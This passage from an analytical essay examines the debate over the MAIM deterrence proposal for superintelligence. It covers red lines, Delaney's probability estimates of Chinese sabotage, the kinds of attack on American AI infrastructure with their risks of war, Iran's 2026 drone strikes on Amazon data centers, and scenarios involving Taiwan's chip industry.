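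Abecassis's most interesting evidence comes from tabletop exercises, including the *AI 2027* exercise. The teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even kinetic strikes could stop AI development altogether, though he admits that his sample is limited. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* follows the same pattern. His account gives outsiders some idea of how the players behaved, but not of how much risk of war the Chinese teams thought they were taking.

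A delay can still matter a lot to a close competitor. If progress depended only on the amount of hardware, losing 11% of it would stretch a 12-month project to about 13½ months. That would halve the gap for a Chinese company that was three months behind, though it would be little use to Russia. Abecassis is right that such an attack would not deny the Americans superintelligence, but China might only need to avoid being a distant second.

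Hendrycks and Khoja answer mainly by lowering the standard of success. Rehman and colleagues had pointed out that giving up one's AI program costs about as much as losing it to an attack, so a determined state might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat would be useful even then:

- The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research.
- Rivals could aim their threats at the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion, and so push the racing state towards safer ones.
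- Gradually stronger attacks would show it how alarmed its rivals were.
- If it ignored all this and refused inspections, its intentions would be clear, and the others could justifiably consider what to do next.

They don't believe a state that foresaw this response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but a less convincing defense of the original comparison with MAD, because a threat that slows an opponent is much weaker than one that deters it entirely. Abecassis expects this weakness to lead states to escalate, because an attacker that cannot do enough harm by attacking the AI project will have to threaten something else the victim values.

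Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, among them clear attribution and forces that survive a first strike. They found four missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja object to using MAD as the test. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the rival attacks as soon as it sees an intolerable project. They also argue that it does not depend on attribution, because the fear of losing the project can deter a developer who would never learn who was responsible. Both points are fair for the developer, but attribution still matters greatly to the attacker, whose risk of war depends on whether Washington finds out who was responsible.

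### Red lines and observation

A saboteur must also know when to act. Deterrence theorists call the act that triggers a response a red line. Abecassis argues that a rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and that other states must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Hendrycks suggested that one such line could be a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. This would probably take months, and other states could detect it.

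Abecassis replies that a line drawn at the recursion is about as late as anyone could react. If the recursion ran its course in days or weeks, the rival would have no time left. Companies also approach it gradually, as AI takes over more of their research, so there may be no clear moment when the line is crossed. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. An earlier line, based on what a model can do, is also difficult to apply because developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities and can increase them after training ends.

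Abecassis also argues that the paper's proposal for inspections is circular. The threat of attack is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to threaten an attack. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets other than dangerous AI projects, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If it proved faster, inspections would allow states to agree on earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. Courts enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably", and no country has taken down the American power grid in a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. They accept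 that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, and expect governments to clarify their limits through talks. If talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

That last suggestion avoids the circularity, but China would have to attack an American project to explain what it objects to, and hope that Washington understood the attack as a message. The example of the power grid also counts against MAIM. It suggests that fear of American retaliation keeps China from destructive cyberattacks on American infrastructure. An attack on the power plant beside a data center, one of the middle steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, could easily be such an attack.

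AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, published Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* in 2025. Arnold argues that spies who count chips and data centers may miss advances in algorithms, as American officials did when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast to follow, and it takes place in many laboratories at once. Spying for early warning looks much like spying to steal the technology, so it raises tensions.

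Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that superintelligence would probably leave no trace comparable to those left by the first Soviet atomic test. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of that test on paper filters, and some senior American officials still refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over.

Arnold thinks a government so unsure of its rival's progress might attack rather than wait. If it strikes unnecessarily, it faces retaliation, but if it waits and is wrong, the rival dominates it permanently. Each side may also strike first because it fears an imminent attack on its own AI project. Only an attack driven by that fear would be pre-emptive in the strict sense; what Hendrycks and Khoja call "preemption" is preventive. Rehman and colleagues shared the worry about instability, warning of a "hair-trigger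 balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has these dangers and that inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce them. They have a point, since Washington and Beijing would misread each other without MAIM too. But their reply makes the prediction somewhat less clear-cut, because if China attacked an American data center on faulty intelligence, deterrence would have failed.

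In scenarios with an American lead, China is the one that must monitor its rival, and Arnold believes it has the easier task because Western laboratories are poorly protected and open societies are easier to spy on. His main examples of error are American misreadings of China. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies watch OpenBrain closely for most of the story, so ignorance doesn't explain Beijing's caution.

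Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can see. This would prevent the development of advanced AI instead of interrupting it near the end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and other MIRI researchers, takes up that aim and proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available.

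### Whether Beijing would accept the risk

Better spies and cyberweapons would answer many of the objections above, but China's leaders might still be unwilling to use them. Wildeford and Delaney press this point hardest. They argue that MAIM works as a prediction only if China both knows it is about to be dominated and is willing to risk war, and that either condition could fail.

They start with the ordinary view today, that training a model is a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a data center would be an outrage. To order a strike anyway, Chinese leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence was near and would be decisive. They might also expect their nuclear forces to survive, which would make an American lead less frightening.

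Sabotage could also provoke American retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the decision rule, the threat of nuclear retaliation raises both w, the chance of a major war, and W, its cost. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this threat more lightly than any other part of the calculation.

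Abecassis is less sure how risk would affect leaders' decisions. Leaders often dislike gambles, which could keep them from attacking as well as from racing. But fear, ambition, domestic politics or a sense of approaching crisis could make them bolder than usual. He calls for research on how American and Chinese attitudes to risk differ, which implies that participants in the debate had not yet examined their most important assumption about China.

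On the point about norms, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect this to change as security officials grasp what it could do. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. Their argument has some moral force but is legally shaky, because international law usually rejects preventive attacks, so they would need to show that a superintelligence project is itself something like an imminent attack.

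They say much less about retaliation. They do not discuss the 2018 Review or explain why Beijing would prefer a nuclear crisis to American dominance. They do expect states to start with milder attacks, which should carry less risk but are also less likely to stop an American project.

### Mazarr's alternative

After the RAND commentary, Mazarr returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* with his own proposal. He thinks MAIM is designed for a sudden leap that is unlikely to happen. In his view, superintelligence will more likely arrive in many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others, and its successes will take years to lead to factories, medicines and weapons. If so, China will not face a single moment when it must either attack or submit.

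He also describes how the Chinese see the race, which the other contributions do not. He writes that most reports on official views agree that Chinese experts do not for now expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This evidence is second-hand and could change quickly, but it bears directly on p and is evidence against the assumption that Chinese analysts share the fears of their American counterparts.

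In a newer sign of alarm, China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026). That is still a narrower fear than subjugation by a superintelligence, and it doesn't show that China would accept a war to prevent that outcome.

Mazarr's strategy has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would show restraint in using its new capabilities. American intelligence would follow foreign AI programs much more closely. The United States would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and its society harder to damage by dispersing, hiding and defending data centers and by protecting critical infrastructure. He calls the result "Resilient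 Equilibrium". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a more resilient AI sector to deter conflict.

Mazarr argues that the nuclear peace of the Cold War rested on each side's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, which made striking first pointless. MAIM would instead make both sides permanently ready to strike first.

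He and Hendrycks therefore disagree about whether vulnerability is a good thing. Under the decision rule, protecting American data centers lowers q, the chance that an attack succeeds, which makes an attack less attractive whatever Beijing's attitude to war. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic. They may be right about the period when the protection is still being built. Suppose an attack has an even chance of success today but would have only a 10% chance in two years. With p at 0.3 and the other values as before, the highest risk of war that Beijing would accept falls from about 19% to about 4%. Leaders who put the risk at 10% would see a reason to attack now but not in two years.

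Mazarr's promises of restraint are meant to calm that fear, but he concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The danger would be smaller if the United States protected its data centers early, while Chinese experts still saw the race as gradual and p was low.

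## Oscar Delaney's estimate: six kinds of attack and three probabilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives no odds for the sabotage it predicts. Delaney, Wildeford's co-author and a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave some in December 2025. He collected the strongest arguments he could find on both sides, including some he does not endorse, and reduced the prediction to three premises.

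| Premise | Delaney's probability | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | 70% |
| If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them | about 60% | 42% |
| If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war | about 60% | 25% |

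"Near-total disempowerment" means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and that each government acts as a single decision-maker. He adds that Russia may have a stronger motive than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

He puts the first premise at 70% because he expects Chinese leaders to understand AI much better as its effects grow, with help from spies in poorly protected American laboratories. He goes no higher because the idea of a decisive strategic advantage may remain too futuristic for the Chinese establishment. Hendrycks and Khoja expect any powerful state to see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat, which would put this premise close to 100%. A commenter on Delaney's original post thinks 70% is too high, because aging Party officials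 will find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology executives will always be able to assure them that the country is only slightly behind.

The 70% is Delaney's own confidence that China's leaders will come to expect disempowerment. It is separate from p in the decision rule, which is the chance of subjugation as those leaders see it. Delaney could be certain that they will expect disempowerment and still not know whether they would put the chance at 60% or 95%, which would greatly affect how much risk of war they would accept.

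For the third premise, he argues that the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. Beijing might also offer to slow its own AI development, which would make an American retreat easier. But hawks in Washington might see any retreat as weakness, or officials might dismiss the threats because China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence.

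### What the 42% counts

An attack satisfies the second premise only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. If Chinese hackers corrupted a training run and the company recovered in three weeks, the premise would be false. The chance that China tries an attack is therefore higher than 42%.

The 42% also leaves out attacks by a China that does not expect to be disempowered. Another reader, commenting under Delaney's post, argues that Beijing's instinct to keep strategic parity is reason enough to weaken American projects or steal from them. If there is a 20% chance of an effective attack in the 30% of cases where the first premise is false, the total rises from 42% to 48%.

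Because of the six-month condition, the 60% depends on both how willing China is to attack and how effective its attacks are. The same reader thinks China is about 95% likely to use mild measures and 20% likely to go as far as direct strikes. If China strikes only when the mild measures fail, and strikes always cause a six-month delay, the mild measures would still have to succeed about 53% of the time for the total to reach 60%. Abecassis, who expects developers to recover from tampering, would probably consider that success rate too high. The 60% is therefore right only if covert attacks are very effective or China is considerably bolder than this reader expects.

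By Delaney's own definition, AI has already been slowed by at least six months once the second premise is true, so the probability of that delay is 42%. He describes the final 25% as the chance that the whole process causes such a delay, but it is the chance that the delay happens and Washington also backs down. In the remaining 17% of cases, China does serious damage and the United States refuses to give way. Some of these cases would lead to war, while in others American companies would carry on in better-protected data centers.

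The definition also fits deterrence poorly. If a Chinese threat persuaded the United States not to race, China would have no need to attack. The second premise would then be false, even though MAIM had worked as its proponents hoped.

### How the result moves with the inputs

| Probabilities of the three premises | Effective attack | Effective attack and American retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney: 70%, 60%, 60% | 42% | 25% |
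| First premise certain: 100%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 36% |
| First premise halved: 35%, 60%, 60% | 21% | 13% |
| All 10 points higher: 80%, 70%, 70% | 56% | 39% |
| All 10 points lower: 60%, 50%, 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Reader, mild measures: 90%, 95%, 70% | 86% | 60% |
| Reader, direct strikes: 90%, 20%, 70% | 18% | 13% |

It is easy to be wrong by ten points in the same direction on every premise with guesses like these, and that would move the final figure from 25% to 15% or 39%. The reader's figures are not strictly comparable because they do not require a six-month delay, but they show that the answer depends more on which attacks somebody has in mind than on any of the small adjustments.

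Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent" and multiplies the three probabilities. The multiplication does not require independence, because his second probability is already conditional on the first premise being true, and his third on both. But changing one figure and leaving the others alone can give a wrong result.

He partly concedes this when he notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If the chance of an American retreat rose to 80% and the other figures stayed fixed, the final result would be 34%. But Beijing would probably notice the change and become bolder. If that raised the chance of an attack to 75%, the result would be 42%. A credible American promise to retaliate might instead cut the chance of a retreat to 40% and the chance of an attack to 45%, making the result 13%.

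The first two premises are also linked, because Delaney expects the strength of China's convictions to determine how far it escalates. Evidence that raised the first probability should therefore usually raise the second. The kind of attack links the second premise to the third. Washington could absorb a hacked training run without choosing a response, but a missile strike would force it to either retaliate or back down.

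### Reasons for and against the second premise

The main argument that China would attack rests on the commitment problem. Delaney points out that Washington has sometimes sought to change governments that challenged its core interests, and that most states put their sovereignty above everything else. The Pentagon's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, supports the second point. It lists the Party's control of the country first among three "core interests" on which Beijing will not compromise.

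Delaney considers two reasons why China might feel safer than this suggests. First, the United States could write into the rules for its AI models that they must never help to overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt to build a model without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. Second, the United States might have the power to remove the Party but decide it wasn't worth doing. Confronting China could divert resources from an economic boom, end valuable trade and, if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, put American cities at risk. But he notes that the United States might act early to prevent China from becoming a threat again once it caught up.

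Fear of escalation is the strongest argument on the other side. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and AI infrastructure is so closely connected to the economy and the armed forces that Washington might see an attack as broader than Beijing intended. The Pentagon finds that China's armed forces have instructions to avoid war when possible and to fight only wars they can win, but it also sees growing comfort with escalation, including against the United States, in recent Chinese military writing. These findings are an American reading of Chinese texts, mostly about a regional conflict such as one over Taiwan, and the instructions themselves are secret. The findings are still more direct evidence about risk tolerance than *Superintelligence Strategy* offers.

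China might also see no need to attack because it expects to stay close behind, through theft if necessary. Delaney replies that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models.

Another objection is that there is no clear red line. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney thinks an unclear limit can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure its aircraft would never be shot down. The comparison helps explain why the United States might be cautious. It is weaker evidence that China would act, because NATO countries are defending their own airspace, while China would be attacking another country's territory.

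Finally, the Chinese government might not overcome the norm against missile strikes on civilian AI projects in time, though Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already normal. He settles on 60% because the strategic case for attacking seems strong to him, but acting on it would be psychologically and institutionally hard. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

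Most of the objections apply far more to missile strikes than to hacking. A single probability for the premise hides this difference, but Delaney's list of six kinds of attack, ordered from least to most severe, makes it clearer. He expects each kind to be much less likely than the milder ones.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers would be the easiest for Beijing, because it already has many of the necessary skills. The best evidence of these skills is the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI assessed that the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks on critical infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict (CISA, 2024). The agencies based this on their own work at organizations the group had broken into. The affected sectors included communications, energy, transportation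 and water, according to TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024).

Volt Typhoon shows that China has been willing to prepare such attacks in peacetime and to risk discovery. Its discovery did not lead to war, but preparing an attack is much less provocative than carrying one out. The agencies connect the preparations with attacks made after a conflict has begun, and the Pentagon thinks China probably chose the targets to undermine American support for Taiwan. None of these accounts links the intrusions to stopping an AI project.

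The likely damage may also be too small. The Pentagon judges that Chinese cyberattacks could, at a minimum, cause local disruptions to infrastructure such as a natural gas pipeline, lasting days to weeks. That is far short of six months, but repeated attacks could add up, and a corrupted model might take longer to repair than a pipeline.

Delaney also suggests that China could hide malicious code in American AI systems, or merely claim that it had. If the US armed forces then hesitated to rely on those systems, the United States would find it harder to turn its lead into military dominance. Such a bluff carries little risk of war, but it might not delay AI development at all.

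Retaliation would depend on the damage and on whether Washington could identify the attacker. The Pentagon reports that Chinese state hackers infected a worldwide network of 200,000 internet devices in 2024, and that such networks help conceal who is behind an attack. An American response in kind seems most likely after a limited attack. One commenter on Delaney's post thinks that trading cyberattacks could give both sides an outlet and keep them from escalating, since hawks would have to explain why a more dangerous response was better.

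### Covert sabotage and assassination

China would need people in the United States to physically sabotage a data center without revealing its own role. Delaney imagines it secretly hiring American criminals to damage a site or its connections. Russia has used similar methods in Europe. In 2024, men working for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, set fire to a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Britain prosecuted the men and took diplomatic measures rather than using force.

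The London case shows that hired criminals give the sponsoring government some distance from the crime, but also get caught and talk. A single fire would hardly delay American AI by six months, while a coordinated series would give investigators many more chances to find the sponsor. If they traced the attacks to Beijing, the United States could respond with sanctions, expulsions, cyberattacks or sabotage in China, and it would face stronger pressure to use force if people had died.

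Delaney ranks frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers as more severe than blowing up a data center. China would have to kill American residents repeatedly, in a country where its agents are already closely watched. The closest precedent is the killing of several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, which most observers attribute to Israel. Iran did not start a war over those deaths, and its nuclear program continued.

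That precedent is a poor guide to American behavior. Iran was weaker than its attacker and had no nuclear weapons, so it had good reasons for restraint that the United States would lack. AI research depends on thousands of people at competing companies, so it is doubtful that a few deaths would delay it by six months. A campaign large enough to do so would be very hard to hide, and it would probably unite the American public against Beijing and make an American retreat, the third premise, less likely.

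### Conventional missile strikes

China could not hide a missile attack on American territory, because American satellites and radar would track the launch. The nearest recent precedent is from May 2025, when India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, struck each other's territory with conventional missiles and stopped fighting after four days. This suggests that a missile attack would not inevitably lead to a major war. But India and Pakistan have fought each other many times, and neither was trying to cripple the other's most important industry.

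China's ability to carry out such a strike is uncertain. In an endnote, Delaney says that China's DF-41 and DF-5B long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear. This might make Beijing especially reluctant to use them.

Delaney published his essay on December 9, 2025. Two weeks later the Pentagon listed another missile, the DF-27, as a conventional weapon already in service that can hit targets on land and has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. This makes China the first country publicly known to field a conventional intercontinental missile, according to Erickson (2025) in *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*. He calculates that it can reach Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States.

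The northwestern states are within 8,000 km of China, but northern Virginia and Texas, which have some of the country's largest concentrations of data centers, are more than 9,000 km away. The DF-27 could therefore threaten some American AI infrastructure but probably not most of it. The other conventional systems in the Pentagon's list have shorter ranges, up to 5,500 km for missiles launched from bombers. These limits are consistent with Rehman and colleagues' doubts about a large non-nuclear attack on the other side's homeland.

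The new missile could still cause a misunderstanding. Erickson includes the DF-27 among the missile families that have both conventional and nuclear-capable versions, and warns that their use could lead an opponent to misjudge the warhead in a crisis. American commanders who saw one approaching would have only minutes to decide what it carried. An older TWZ article, *China May Acquire Conventionally Armed ICBMs*, explains why Beijing might want such a weapon anyway: it could threaten the American mainland without using nuclear weapons, and so with less risk of nuclear retaliation. A conventional DF-27 strike is probably less likely to lead to nuclear war than a nuclear strike, but having the conventional option may tempt leaders to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

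### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

When Delaney wrote, no country was known to have deliberately bombed a data center. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payments and delivery apps in the region failed. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes another attack at the start of April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies.

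An Iranian news agency said the attack on Amazon's data center in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such data centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American armed forces run some of their computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, but outsiders have not established whether the attacks affected any military work.

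According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. These were therefore not preventive attacks on an AI project. Iran was already at war, so the attacks added little to the risk of starting one. They also took place in the Gulf, not the United States. They are therefore almost no evidence of what Washington would do if China bombed a data center on American soil in peacetime.

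They do weaken the argument from norms, because a government has now openly attacked commercial data centers and defended doing so on military grounds. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East. Chinese planners who once saw data centers as civilian property might come to see them as ordinary wartime targets, at least in a war over Taiwan.

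The damage also shows how hard the six-month condition is to meet. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported that the disruption was local and limited, because Amazon designs its services to survive the loss of a single data center. At the end of April, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that repairs would take several more months. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that by September, more than six months after the first attacks, Amazon had concluded that it could not recover the data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still offline. But most customers had moved to other regions, and Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

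So drones can disable a data center for more than six months while delaying its owner's AI work by far less. Training a frontier model might be more vulnerable than running a bank's website, because it can depend on one very large site. Even then, an American company could rent or requisition computing power elsewhere, and China would probably have to hit many sites to cause a six-month delay.

### Nuclear attacks

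The last two actions on the list are tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere. Either would require China to abandon its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which the Pentagon says China still reaffirms. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has used one against a nuclear-armed opponent.

Tactical nuclear weapons are lower-yield weapons intended for limited use. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing some with yields below 10 kilotons, but says they are for limited counterstrikes on military targets. It considers two regional delivery systems best suited to carry them. To hit a data center in Virginia, China would need an intercontinental missile, and Washington would have little reason to regard such a strike as "tactical". The United States would probably retaliate with nuclear weapons, and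 its arsenal is several times larger than China's, which had a little over 600 warheads in 2024.

A high-altitude nuclear detonation produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. An American test above the Pacific in 1962 showed a small part of this effect when it put out streetlights in Hawaii and damaged satellites. Delaney thinks such an attack could set American AI back by years and that the United States probably could not prevent it. It is the most effective action on his list and by far the least targeted, since it would also disable power, water and hospitals across much of the country.

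American nuclear submarines at sea would survive, and their commanders could expect orders to retaliate. In the decision rule, w, the chance of a major war, would then be close to 100%. However much China's leaders feared American AI, they could justify the attack only if they thought a nuclear war would be less bad than subjugation.

### One probability, very different risks of war

The table shows what Delaney's 42% would mean if every effective attack were of the same kind. The middle column contains invented figures, chosen only to reflect the differences described above.

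| Kind of attack | Chance that it leads to major war | Overall chance of an attack that leads to war |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 2% | 0.8% |
| Covert sabotage | 5% | 2% |
| Assassinations | 15% | 6% |
| Conventional missiles | 50% | 21% |
| Tactical nuclear strikes | 95% | 40% |
| High-altitude nuclear detonations | 98% | 41% |

A more realistic forecast would mix the kinds of attack. Suppose that 85% of effective attacks are cyberattacks or covert sabotage, which carry an average 3% chance of war, 12% are conventional missile strikes and 3% are nuclear. The overall chance of war is about 5%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from missile and nuclear strikes, although they make up 15% of the attacks. Doubling the nuclear share to 6%, and cutting the share of the mildest attacks to match, would raise the chance of war by about a quarter but leave the 42% unchanged.

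The same problem affects any attempt to infer Beijing's risk tolerance. Delaney's 60% could fit a Chinese leadership that would never accept more than a 5% chance of war, if its hackers were good enough. It could also fit a leadership prepared to fire missiles at even odds of war because its hackers had failed. Delaney supports the second premise by giving reasons for the 60%, but those reasons do not indicate which of these two governments he expects. To show that, he would have to estimate separately how likely China is to use each kind of attack and how likely each is to work. Only the reader who separated mild measures from direct strikes has started to do this, giving 95% for mild measures and 20% for direct strikes.

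## Taiwan as the target: would an AI race make Beijing move?

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States, because American companies get most of their AI chips from Taiwan, about 160 km off the Chinese coast. Lin (2026), in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, put Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips at over 90% and its share of AI servers at about 90%. Lin Chia-lung is Taiwan's foreign minister and has an interest in making the island sound indispensable. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, also write that virtually all leading AI chips come from Taiwan, mostly from TSMC.

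Discussions of Taiwan and the AI race often conflate four scenarios. China might seize TSMC's plants, destroy them, or blockade the island to control its exports. A war might also start for reasons that predate the AI race and slow AI as a side effect. The scenarios differ in which countries end up with the chips, and they imply very different attitudes to war in Beijing.

### Seizing the plants

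If Chinese forces captured TSMC's factories intact, China would take over the United States' main chip supplier. This scenario underlies Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan*, an article about a September 2025 congressional hearing. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, testified that current trends pointed to human-level AI by 2029. He also said a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression" because Beijing would cut off the supply of chips.

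Hammond was describing the consequences of a takeover. The reporter, not Hammond, connects AGI with Beijing's motives, suggesting that a takeover could give China a lasting advantage in AI and that its leaders might accept a depression in return. The article offers no evidence about how those leaders weigh such a trade. It does include state-run Chinese media among those increasingly open to the possibility of AGI by 2029, but gives no examples.

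China would probably not gain much from seizing Taiwan's chip factories. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip industry in a shooting war. Even if the factories survived, TSMC's engineers, who are part of its advantage, might refuse to work for an occupier. The factories also need imported equipment, including lithography machines, which Washington already tries to keep out of China. An attempted seizure could therefore leave both China and the United States without the chips.

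The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China takes control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. China disrupts the island's trade with military "exercises" until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. A buyer with Chinese state credit then offers to purchase 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion instead of $357 billion. Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's air and sea traffic if Taipei and TSMC accept. American companies could still buy from TSMC under Chinese control.

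An invasion would be much riskier for Beijing than the forced sale. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges in its Annual Threat Assessment that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely challenging and quite likely to fail, especially if the United States intervened. Under the forced sale, an American president would have to fire the first shot, and China could call off its exercises if the danger grew. Beijing might therefore try the forced sale even if it were much less willing to risk war.

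### Destroying the plants

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *TSMC Risk* (January 2026) that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to remove TSMC, denying its chips to everyone. Unlike the early American nuclear monopoly, he writes, American AI depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. He had already called the chip situation "very precarious" in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025).

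This strategy has the same timing problem as the hawks' proposal in *AI 2027*, since the chips already in American data centers would keep working. To prevent the advantage, China would have to fire its missiles before its leaders were sure the advantage was coming.

China would lose its supply of Taiwanese chips, and perhaps its own chip plants too. The essay on war timelines suggests that the United States might bomb those plants, especially if somebody had bombed TSMC's. According to the essay, they would be more likely to survive a war that is not mainly about AI. China would therefore be most likely to lose its own chip industry if its attack were openly aimed at American AI.

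Missiles fired at Taiwan would be less likely to start a war with the United States than missiles fired at Virginia, and Washington would have to decide whether to fight for factories that had already been destroyed. The strikes would still kill Taiwanese civilians and might bring in American forces. Thompson's strategy therefore requires Chinese leaders to fear an American advantage enough to take that risk without getting any closer to unification.

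### Blockading the island

A blockade could stop all chip exports, which would cut American supply about as much as destroying the plants, but Beijing could reverse it. Beijing might also prefer to let the chips through. Doomberg's *Flipping the Script* quotes a scenario in which China takes control of Taiwan's trade and AI chips continue to reach the United States "at least for now", so American companies lose no computing power at first. Washington has to choose between accepting Chinese control and escalating, and one of its options is to destroy TSMC's plants itself so that China cannot use them.

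China might even gain computing power from a move on Taiwan. According to the essay on war timelines, Beijing could use a blockade or the capture of some outlying islands to bargain for looser export controls, or for technology from TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. An American government that did not take AGI seriously might consider this a small concession.

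Of the three deliberate moves, a partial blockade carries the least risk of war, because Beijing can tighten or relax it as Washington responds. But American warships might escort merchant ships through the blockade, and a collision or a nervous captain could start fighting that both governments wanted to avoid.

### A war about something else

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Xi Jinping might go to war over unification before he or his successor pays serious attention to AGI. The essay says AI forecasters usually assume any conflict over Taiwan would be about AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, Party members discuss a blockade or invasion only because of the American advantage in chips. In another scenario it mentions, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

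The essay cites prediction markets that gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These figures imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens by the end of 2027. The essay treats the 22% as slightly too high and disclaims expertise on China. The markets cover invasions for any reason, so they don't measure how likely AI is to be the cause.

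The argument depends on AGI being some years away, because the sooner AGI arrives, the less likely an unrelated war is to come first. When the argument was made, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expected superintelligence in the 2030s, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines.

In this story, China's leaders will risk war over Taiwan but not to stop American AI. A war over Taiwan could still damage computing power just as severely, and it might persuade both governments that AI was decisive. According to the essay, assassinations, secret government AI projects, and attacks on chip plants and data centers could follow.

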